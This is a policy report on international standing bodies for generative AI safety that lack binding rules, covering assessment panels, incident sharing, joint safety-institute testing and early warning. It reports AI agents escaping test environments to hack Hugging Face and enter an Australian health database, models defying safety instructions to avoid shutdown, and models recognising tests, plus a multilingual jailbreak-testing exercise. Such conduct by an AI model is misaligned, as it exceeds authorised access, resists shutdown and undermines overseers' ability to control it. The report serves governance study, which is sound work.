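# International standing bodies for generative AI safety without binding rules

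## What a standing body without binding rules is, and what exists now

A standing international body on generative AI safety is an organisation with a continuing mandate, members and staff. It helps governments understand and reduce the dangers of generative AI. A body that has no power to make or enforce law cannot oblige a state or company to do anything, but it can assess evidence, warn leaders, pass on incident reports, bring governments together and publicly name those who act irresponsibly.

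Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, code or other content. Most of it runs on general-purpose models, which developers train on very large amounts of data and then put to many uses. These models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) noted that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A body with "frontier models" in its remit therefore has to keep updating which models it covers.

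A summit gathers leaders for a day or two and issues a text. A standing body still has staff the following month to check whether the promises were kept. The difference shows in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential, but on who would run a shared arrangement, they went no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

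A binding rule is a legal obligation, such as a treaty duty. Soft law consists of standards, declarations and commitments that create expectations but no legal duty. The Paris Declaration is soft law, and the Dutch government files it as a diplomatic statement. The developers that signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, committed to disclosing the known risks of their models and to building mechanisms that can shut the models down. Failing to do so would not breach a treaty.

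A body can be founded by treaty and still make no binding rules about AI. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China had proposed, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Such an agreement can set the body's membership, headquarters and budget without regulating how developers train models.

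### Legal force and practical consequences

A non-binding text creates no legal obligation, but states may still act on it. The usual example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Ho and colleagues note that many states that are not full members adopt its standards because they see an advantage in doing so. Sometimes third parties apply the pressure. States close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and Ho and colleagues suggest that governments could likewise restrict imports of AI from uncertified countries. The comparison is loose because ICAO works under a treaty, but a non-binding finding could lead to similar restrictions if enough governments chose to act on it.

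A treaty can also be legally binding without having practical effect. The Biological Weapons Convention is in force, but attempts to negotiate a way to verify compliance have failed.

However, a non-binding text changes behaviour only where somebody has a reason to act on it, so a body without legal power has to find or create that reason. The UN formed an expert group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), criticises the existing patchwork of AI principles because compliance often rests on goodwill and "practice belies rhetoric".

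### Information, attention, reputation and coordination

Such a body has four levers for doing so.

A body without binding rules can have influence by providing information, because developers know far more about their models than most governments do. It can do this through assessments, in which experts weigh the available evidence and set out what researchers know, what they dispute and what nobody has studied. It can also do it through incident sharing, in which governments and companies pass on reports of cases where an AI system caused serious harm or nearly did. Two intrusions in 2026 show why a government might want such reports. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source platform for AI models. Two months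 later, the prime minister of Australia revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into an official database of health statistics. A government with a technical account of one such intrusion can search its own systems for signs of another, but a body without legal power cannot compel anyone to provide that account.

An early warning is a notice to decision-makers that a serious risk is rising, given before the harm is certain, and it depends on their attention. By the NYU center's count, 128 of 194 statements in the 2026 General Debate of the UN General Assembly mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Because so many leaders already talk about AI, a warning is useful mainly if it identifies the risk that needs a decision now.

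In public exposure, or naming and shaming, the body publicly names a state or company that falls short of a stated standard. This works through the target's reputation, so it needs a standard clear enough for outsiders to see the shortfall and an audience whose opinion matters to the target, such as customers, investors, voters or other governments. Peer review also relies on reputation, but more quietly. Members scrutinise one member's conduct and either publish the results or keep them among themselves.

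Convening works by helping parties coordinate, and it is most effective when they would all gain from doing the same thing and only need to agree on what that is. For example, regulators who define AI incidents differently cannot compare their counts. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a closed discussion among policy experts, that New York and California have coordinated their definitions. A shared definition needs no enforcement because nobody has much to gain by departing from it.

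A developer that skips a safety test while its rivals carry it out saves time and money, and mutual promises to test do not remove that incentive. Similarly, Ho and colleagues argue that where states have an incentive to undercut each other's commitments, somebody may have to monitor compliance. How much a non-binding body can achieve therefore depends a good deal on whether the main problem is reaching agreement or preventing cheating.

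### Why the problem is international

People can use a model in countries where its developer has no office, and its failures can affect still other countries. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may be ineffective even inside the country that adopts it. In the Australian case, for example, an American company was responsible for the agent, but Australia owned the database.

Few states host the developers of frontier models. According to Tanner and colleagues, the first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (40 experts appointed by the General Assembly) estimated that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%. Most other governments either buy access to frontier models or have no involvement with them. They have also been largely absent from the rule-making. The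 UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, from the OECD's 2019 principles to the 2024 Seoul declaration, and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none.

A state that does host developers worries instead that testing their models thoroughly will put it behind countries that don't. Two countries may therefore both hold back, even if each would prefer that both test than that neither does. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already arguing from national competitiveness, and expected the pressure to grow with the technology. Policy in the summer of 2026 fits that expectation, though it does not prove the motive. The Trump administration chose a voluntary framework for access to new models before their release, and the EU deferred the high-risk obligations of its AI Act by 16 months. An international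 body can ease the fear a little by showing each side what the other is doing, but it cannot remove the advantage a country gains by cheating.

Not every government accepts that the problem calls for international institutions. On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Creating a body without binding rules does not fully answer this objection. Members would give up no legal authority by joining, but Kratsios's concern is that dialogue might lead to global governance later, even if the body starts without binding rules.

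### From an "IAEA for AI" to a panel and a dialogue

The current debate about institutions began in the spring of 2023, when three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to oversee work on superintelligence. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes this history and the many rival proposals that followed, which were modelled on bodies for climate science and aviation.

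Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sorted the ideas then in circulation into four models. One of these, a Commission on Frontier AI, would follow the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which brings scientists together to review climate research. The commission would build expert agreement on what advanced AI can do and what dangers it carries. They doubted this would be easy, because research on the risks of advanced AI was thin and left less settled science to counter political interests. The IPCC's most recent assessment, by comparison, had drawn on 14,000 papers and 234 scientists from 66 states. They thought less formal advisory panels might cope better with the pace of change.

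An Advanced AI Governance Organization, the institutional model with the most power, would set safety standards, help states adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its precedents include FATF, ICAO and the IAEA. In the mildest form of monitoring, states may report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate. A body may also review a country's rules and how well the country enforces them, roughly as FATF does. In the most intrusive form, inspectors might visit large data centres, much as the IAEA's inspectors visit nuclear sites. The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is to get states to agree to it. Setting standards is also difficult, because international standards take a long time to write and AI models keep advancing in the meantime.

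The remaining models concern access and research. A Frontier AI Collaborative, modeled on the international vaccine partnership Gavi, would acquire or develop advanced AI systems and distribute them to countries that lack them. It might spread dangerous capabilities along with the useful ones. An AI Safety Project would gather leading researchers and extensive computing power, as CERN does for particle physics. Developers would have to give outsiders access to their most valuable AI models, and the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build those models.

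Little in this scheme needs binding law. A commission, a collaborative, a research project, standards-writing and the milder kinds of monitoring can all operate with funding and consent. Law becomes hard to avoid when inspectors want to enter a building against its owner's wishes.

The closest early blueprint for a body without such powers came from the Carnegie Council, an American nonprofit concerned with ethics in international affairs. The Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) contains a plan for a Global AI Observatory. The observatory would convene experts and publish an annual report that looked two to three years ahead. It would also keep four registries:

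- harmful incidents
- new and expected applications of AI
- the history of individual systems, including their testing and updates and the experience of states that had deployed them
- the provenance of data, code and models

Countries without the means to evaluate a system themselves could consult its history. The observatory's reports, updated as close to real time as possible, would also help outsiders judge whether systems met agreed standards, which is close to public exposure. The drafters assigned limited enforcement to a separate institution. They wanted the observatory to start at once inside an existing neutral organisation, because they thought a new global body would take time. They did not say how to establish neutrality or how to make developers fill the registries.

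By early 2024, enthusiasm for a single global institution had faded. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank unconnected with the Carnegie Council, instead expected a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping institutions, none of which has authority over the others. It expected non-binding agreements to come first, because treaties take years to negotiate and would be impossible in the near term for many AI issues. It acknowledged that overlapping bodies leave gaps and duplicate each other's work, and that a government that dislikes one forum can turn to another or found its own.

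The UN advisory body made similarly modest proposals in its September 2024 report. It recommended an independent scientific panel that would publish an annual survey of AI's capabilities and risks, with extra reports when new risks emerged. It also recommended a twice-yearly policy dialogue where governments would discuss the panel's findings and voluntarily share significant incidents that had stretched or exceeded the capacity of their own agencies. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would coordinate this work. The advisory body discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend one, and it did not task the panel or the dialogue with naming states or companies that fall short. The General Assembly created both the panel and the dialogue in August 2025.

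Political leaders returned to the bigger idea in the autumn of 2026. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States and China, which have most of the computing power, did not join them. In November Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the proposal.

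### What exists in December 2026

Much as the Carnegie Endowment forecast, several organisations and processes now do parts of the work, with overlapping members and no common leadership.

| Body | Who runs it | Functions it performs | What it lacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed | Assessment, some early warning | Policy recommendations, incident sharing, public exposure | Tanner and colleagues |
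| Global Dialogue (the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance) | The UN, with all 193 member states | Convening | A mandate beyond its second session, in May 2027; public exposure | Tanner and colleagues |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, at the request of governments | Assessment | Convening, incident sharing, public exposure | Carnegie Endowment |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | AI safety institutes and similar government bodies that test advanced models | Convening on test methods, which supports assessment | Worldwide membership, public exposure | Government.nl |
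| Hiroshima Process reporting framework | G7 governments | Information-gathering through companies' own reports | Independent checks on those reports, public exposure | Tanner and colleagues |
| OECD's AI work | The OECD's member governments | Assessment of policy, a common taxonomy for incidents | Representation of all countries, public exposure | Carnegie Council |
| AI for Good Global Commission | The International Telecommunication Union, with heads of state, UN officials and company executives | Convening, mainly on access to technology | A focus on safety, public exposure | Tanner and colleagues |
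| World AI Cooperation Organisation | China as host, with 38 founding members | None yet; it plans partnerships and help for poorer countries | Full operation, Western members, public exposure | Tanner and colleagues |

No body in the table runs a worldwide channel for confidential incident reports. The United States and China have a narrow deal on AI incidents, and the Paris signatories recognised the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements.

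The World AI Cooperation Organisation is the hardest entry to judge. No founding member approved the agreement until China did in November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Anonymous participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said the launch was more about optics than clear commitments, and that few African countries had taken part. The remark about African countries seems too dismissive, since AsiaOne counted ten African signatories.

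As far as the public record shows, no intergovernmental AI body yet practices public exposure in the full sense, which means holding named states or companies to a stated standard and publishing who falls short. The nearest case is a brief on the Hugging Face breach by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel released it on 21 September 2026 and announced it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief's title names OpenAI, and one of its conclusions is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. But the brief covers a single incident, and the panel did not grade OpenAI or compare it with other developers.

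Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model's goals and had sidelined ordinary corporate liability. When the panel's co-chairs presented its first annual report in July, they declined to recommend any policies because they said recommendations would politicise its work on evidence. Publishing a list of irresponsible companies would presumably politicise that work faster, so the panel has a reason to avoid judging companies.

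## Assembling evidence that rival governments accept

Once governments that distrust one another accept the same assessment of the research, they can argue about policy without first arguing about the facts. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) that shared scientific understanding came before progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though they don't think it guarantees cooperation.

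Government involvement makes governments trust an assessment more but scientists trust it less. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that a body loses its scientific credibility if governments are too involved, and that policymakers ignore its findings if governments are not involved enough.

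### Three designs

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments the most control. They help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists write the much longer full report in working groups on themes such as the physical science of climate and ways to limit warming.

The International AI Safety Report gives scientists more freedom. The UK government commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the work and has full editorial control. An interim version came out six months later, and the second full edition followed in 2026.

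The UN Scientific Panel is the newest of the three. The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's terms of reference without a vote in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, which they present at the Global Dialogue, and they may add shorter thematic briefs. Their two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, update the Assembly up to twice a year. The members synthesise existing research, and the resolution gives them no power to test models or demand documents from companies.

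| Step | Climate panel (IPCC) | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Governments help set it | Risks of general-purpose AI only | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Authors | Scientists in thematic working groups | Writers under one chair | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints |
| Evidence | Mainly journal papers | Published sources, including some that no journal has checked | Existing research |
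| Governments' part in the text | Line-by-line approval of the summary | Comments and dissents through an advisory panel | None |
| Time for a full report | Five to seven years | About a year | A year |

### Choosing the scope and the authors

A narrow scope lets authors cover a subject in depth and finish quickly, but it can lose them part of their audience. Pouget and colleagues point out that many countries, including China, France and poorer states, worry about missing the benefits of AI, and a report only on its dangers may frustrate them. Bengio's writers chose a narrow scope that excluded facial recognition and the algorithms that recommend content online. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel published a brief dissent objecting to the interim report's "excessively negative" tone.

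A broad scope brings in more governments but also gives them more to disagree about. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members, China's representative urged them to make capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure) a core issue. By November 2026 the panel had published a brief on it. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* (2026), the panel found that countries have several routes to AI capacity and need not develop frontier models. Other developing countries had raised similar concerns, so China's request may not have been decisive, but a panel limited to safety could not have met it.

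The UN panel's scope is also limited, because Resolution 79/325 excludes military AI. The members take this to rule out malicious uses of chemistry and biology that concern the military domain. Rival governments would probably not have agreed to a panel that examined their weapons, but the exclusion means the shared evidence leaves out the uses they have most reason to fear from one another.

A standing body must also choose between recruiting the best specialists available and forming a group in which every region recognises someone. These aims conflict badly in AI because the expertise is concentrated in so few places. The organisers of the safety report recruited writers from various regions and fields and gave governments seats only on the advisory panel. This was quick, but the UK had set the rules alone, and most of the few dozen countries involved were rich.

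The UN used a more elaborate procedure. The Secretary-General ran an open call with published criteria and recommended 40 names to the General Assembly. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must continue to do so. The UN received more than 2,600 candidacies, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* (2026). The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them and now staff the panel's secretariat.

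Under the nationality limit, the United States and China have two members each, together a tenth of the seats, although companies in those countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. A panel chosen purely for experience with frontier models would draw far more of its members from them, and most of the world would find it easier to dismiss.

The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States, which objects to a UN role in governing AI, voted against it, as did Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 member states recorded no position. The Inquirer reported that an American official also complained of the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel.

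Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the expert's close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject one person without rejecting the other 39. This procedure prevents a hostile government from vetoing individual scientists, but it also leaves the disclosure rules as the only way to act on a well-founded objection to one of them. Those rules must also cover ties to industry. Oweke questions whether the panel can stay free of technology companies' influence when four members work mainly for large American ones.

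### From evidence to an agreed text

IPCC authors rely on peer-reviewed papers, which gives rival governments a fairly neutral test of what counts as evidence. In AI, the same test would exclude much of the best work because researchers often post important results online without peer review. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, therefore cites some sources that were not peer-reviewed. IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, goes further and uses government reports, nonprofit publications and indigenous knowledge where its authors find them credible. A wider range of sources takes more work to assess and makes it easier for a government to attack the source behind a finding it dislikes.

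Outside experts and governments then comment on drafts. Long rounds of comment help IPCC reports stand up to scrutiny, but they are also one reason the reports take years. For the safety report, representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment and record a dissent if the chair did not accept their view. Recording a disagreement is much quicker than resolving it, and it lets readers see a disagreement that a compromise would hide.

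The UN's AI panel began without agreed rules for preparing reports or handling conflicts of interest. In the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member governments sets these rules. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on a full set of principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague resolution. At the appointment meeting, the UK's representative urged the panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed.

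Clear rules matter most for the thematic briefs, which get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Tucker and colleagues criticise the first one, on the Hugging Face breach, for reading motives into the text that AI agents produced. The panel described agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward to benefit the group. It had noted that words such as "goal" and "try" were shorthand for observable behaviour, but "willingly" goes beyond that. Scientists still dispute how far a model's written reasoning explains what it does. An open round of review could have put both views in the brief.

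The designs differ most in their approval process. In the IPCC, government delegates go through the summary sentence by sentence with the scientists in the room, but they do not rewrite the underlying chapters. A government that has agreed to every sentence finds it awkward to reject the findings later. Pouget and colleagues credit this process for the direct use of IPCC findings in national and international policy. It also lets any determined delegation delay approval, which has become harder as climate policy has become more politicised.

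Nobody outside the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI approves its text. The panel said in September that its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", though the secretariat gives administrative help and other support on request. The members vouch for a broad consensus, but none has to endorse every point. The richer countries insisted on this independence. Developing countries had wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and a larger part in nominating its experts.

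The panel's members include Americans, Chinese, a Russian and an Iranian, so their consensus crosses political lines. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised how quickly experts from different countries had reached it. However, the members serve in a personal capacity and cannot commit their governments, so the American government can ignore the panel's report even though two Americans helped write it.

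An IPCC summary stays unchanged for years after publication because revising it would mean negotiating it again. The UN panel posted its Hugging Face brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post later versions at the same address and list the earlier ones, so readers will be able to see what changed. The brief appeared less than three months after the agents' activity ended, a pace that line-by-line approval by governments could hardly have matched.

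### What the panel found in July 2026

The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue. Their main warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) supported this warning partly with test scores. The top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

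The tests are becoming less informative. Models score almost perfectly on more and more of them, may have memorised the answers in training, and can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. The members also found that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. They cited laboratory experiments in which models broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

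They reported that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of these models.

The members handled conflicting evidence on jobs sensibly. One American study had found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The members reported both results and took the difference as a sign that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. Two studies are not enough to establish that explanation, but reporting both lets governments see what the disagreement is about.

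The panel's members also listed questions they could not yet answer confidently. Nobody knows whether productivity gains in single tasks will add up to growth across an economy, or how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. Evidence is also thin on whether rules and voluntary commitments work, which is awkward for a panel meant to inform governance. The members had counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, few of which came with any measure of their real effects.

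The members deferred much to their first comprehensive report, which they will present at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Before then, they plan briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Their terms run until February 2029, but the General Assembly may decide whether the panel continues in its present form during the session that opens in September 2027. Governments may well judge the panel mainly on the 2027 report.

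The ban on recommendations has proved hard to follow. In the July report, the members said that sustained dialogue between developers, governments and scientists was critical, and described a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for hosting it. A government that already suspects the UN of seeking a larger role will read this as advocacy.

### When developers hold the evidence

All three designs depend on research that others have done and made available, which is a severe limit for frontier models. The panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The law requires some disclosures, but without standardised independent testing of the kind medicines and aircraft undergo, the public largely has to rely on developers' goodwill.

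The members describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early do so on weak evidence, while those that wait for proof may find it is too late to intervene. An assessment cannot remove this dilemma, but the members can use it to state how confident they are and what further observations would change their minds. This helps leaders decide in advance how much proof they need before acting on a warning.

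*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), published five days before the Bletchley summit, was an early attempt to get at companies' data. Its seven authors included Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic; Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI; and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They took inspiration from the IPCC but wanted a narrower body that would assess what AI could do, how fast it was improving and the resulting risks to safety and security, leaving other issues to other forums. Its experts would estimate when AI might reach technical milestones and help produce measurements where no agreed ones existed.

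The proposed panel would have no regulatory or policymaking authority, and it would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing detailed information. This arrangement is plausible and suits the companies, but a panel that relies on developers' continued trust has a reason not to publish what embarrasses them. Suleyman and colleagues wanted stable funding to keep the panel independent, but they left open where the money would come from and how to win broad international support.

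Later bodies kept the focus on evidence but lacked the same access to confidential data. In 2024 the safety report had no mechanism for using proprietary or classified data, and the UN panel's terms do not provide one either. Pouget and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary collect test results and usage data from companies, remove or combine the sensitive details, and pass the rest to scientists. Reporting requirements, or legal protection for companies that disclose problems, could encourage companies to give accurate information. Both need national laws, which an international body without binding rules would have to rely on its members to pass.

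The brief on the Hugging Face breach drew on better evidence than usual. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), the panel's members used disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But this incident had an outside victim that could give its own account. When a failure stays inside one company, there may be no other account to check the company's against.

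### Joint tests by AI safety institutes

Governments can also produce evidence themselves through their AI safety institutes. Several of these work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

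In 2025 Singapore's institute led a joint exercise to test whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. All the founding members except the United States took part. They tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Both a language model and human annotators judged the answers.

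The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the pattern differed by type of harm. The participants also compared the automatic judge's verdicts with those of the human annotators and found that its reliability also varied. They concluded that translators should adapt prompts to the local culture and that annotators need clearer guidelines.

A review of published studies could not have shown this as clearly. If one team tests a model in French and another tests a different model in Korean, with different prompts and scoring, nobody can tell whether the language or the method explains the difference in results. Governments also have less reason to distrust a result that their own staff helped to produce. The UN panel's members later reviewed the wider literature and reported that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, which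 is consistent with the results of the joint exercise.

Open-weight models are the easy case, however, because testers don't need permission. To repeat the exercise on an unreleased frontier model, the institutes would need the developer's consent. China was not a founding member of the network and took no part in the exercise, so the exercise has shown only that friendly governments can test together, which is much easier than getting rivals to do so.

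### Why one process is not enough

Pouget and 23 colleagues, drawing on an expert workshop in July 2024, argue that no single process can be fast, inclusive and rigorous at once. When more governments take part, drafting slows down and political interests influence the wording. Strict standards of evidence exclude the newest information, much of which companies have not published. A small group of scientists can keep up with the technology, but governments that had no part in the work have little stake in its conclusions.

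They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments involved in the drafting as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists outside the UN would write a narrower annual report on the risks of advanced AI. They considered three hosts for the annual report and found none ideal. They rated the OECD the most competent, but its members are mostly rich and aligned with the West. The International Science Council, a worldwide association of scientific bodies, was more independent and inclusive but often raises money project by project. The network of safety institutes had technical knowledge but included too few countries. If there could be only one report, they thought a UN-led one would probably be the most viable.

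The UN then created an annual report by independent scientists that no government approves, which is nearly the opposite of what Pouget and colleagues had advised. The most similar existing model is the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, where governments supply data and review drafts but do not approve the result. Pouget and colleagues had considered that model and thought it less suitable for AI, because radiation science is relatively stable and only 31 countries sit on the committee. There are now two quick reports by scientists, but no slower one whose findings governments have accepted sentence by sentence. The resolution partly makes up for this by having the co-chairs of the 2027 Global Dialogue consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. But these would be agreements about policy, and governments could reach them while still disputing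 the science.

Stale findings are the easiest sign of failure to spot. A five-year assessment that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would not appear until November 2027. Even annual reports go out of date quickly. In July 2026 the UN panel wrote that, if the trend continued, AI agents would soon complete programming tasks that take people days or weeks. By December agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The forecast was right, but a minister still relying on the July text in December would have been planning for something that had already begun. A useful check is to count how many of a report's main findings go out of date before the next edition appears.

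Diluted wording is harder to detect because readers do not know what the sentence said before. Critics have accused the IPCC of understating climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. In April 2014, governments meeting in Berlin removed figures from the summary of its report on limiting climate change. The figures, which grouped countries' emissions by income, stayed in the full report, so anyone could compare the two. That comparison is the best available test for dilution, but it works only if the scientists publish their own text alongside the approved summary. The UN's AI panel has no government delegates to satisfy, but its 40 members can also weaken a sentence while seeking broad consensus, and outsiders could not tell without published drafts or dissents.

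Duplicated reports waste the time of small governments, which have few officials to read them, and can make evidence look stronger than it is. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and also co-chairs the UN panel. The panel's July report cites the 2026 safety report on both the evidence dilemma and developers' goodwill. A government that reads both may think that two bodies reached these conclusions independently. Pouget and colleagues had warned the UN against relying on the independent safety report as its only source on advanced AI, mainly because some states would feel excluded. They suggested a written agreement between the two bodies that sets out who covers what and how one uses the other's findings. It would also help if each body marked the conclusions it took from the other.

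## Warning leaders about emerging risks

People who issue a warning ask particular people to decide something by a set date, while those who write an assessment address no one in particular. The UN Scientific Panel's members reported in July 2026 that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities, but they left each reader to work out what to do about it. To turn that finding into an early warning, someone would have had to send it to, say, the ministers responsible for power grids and ask them to decide by October whether to keep AI agents off the grid's control systems until testers had checked the agents.

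A body asked to warn leaders about emerging risks has to decide before the evidence is complete. It can stay silent before a disaster, or raise the alarm about one that never happens. Its designers should choose in advance which mistake they would rather risk, because once a crisis starts, everyone involved has a reputation to protect.

### From indicator to decision

The work starts with indicators, which are measurements that staff check on a schedule. At a meeting in New York in September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, suggested a way to choose them. He said serious risks arise when an AI system has a goal that conflicts with what people want, enough capability to pursue it and an environment that lets it act (ChinaTechNews, *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). Staff could track each condition separately, for example by measuring how often agents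 disobey instructions in tests, how long a task agents can finish alone, and how many agents run with access to the open internet. Incident reports would supply some of the figures.

The next element is a trigger, a condition written down in advance that obliges staff to consider a warning. It needs to be specific, such as "Two AI safety institutes independently find that a model can plan an attack on a power grid", because people can argue for months about whether a vague condition like "Capabilities become concerning" has been met. Fixed triggers miss dangers that nobody foresaw, so staff also need permission to raise an alarm on their own judgement, as long as they record their reasons.

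Someone must have the authority to issue a warning. A single official can act within hours but has to withstand pressure from the largest members without support. A warning from a committee of governments carries more weight, but the government with the most to lose can delay it. One compromise is for outside experts to advise and one official to decide.

An official of a standing body can warn leaders about an emerging risk confidentially or publicly. In a confidential briefing, the official can name a company or describe a weakness that attackers could use, and ministers can ask basic questions without embarrassment. But ministers can also ignore the warning without anyone outside the briefing knowing. A public warning reaches governments that were not briefed, but it can cause the harm it warns about, as when talk of a weak bank starts a run on it. Security researchers who find a software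 flaw often tell the vendor privately and set a date for publication, and a standing body could do the same with ministers.

The warning should include policy options, at least one of them cheap and easy to reverse, and an estimate of the harm that waiting would cause. A body that isn't allowed to recommend policies can still describe several and say what each would probably achieve.

Finally, after a fixed period, the staff record whether each government acted, declined and gave a reason, or never answered. This takes almost no effort, but without the record nobody can later tell a warning that governments heeded from a false alarm, since no disaster follows in either case.

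### A closed briefing for finance ministers

In 2009, the G20 governments asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to set up a confidential warning system for finance, called the Early Warning Exercise. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and its decisions are not legally binding. Twice a year, during the IMF's main meetings, the two bodies brief about 50 ministers and central bank governors. The briefings cover tail risks (unlikely events that would do great damage) and how trouble in one market or country could spread to others.

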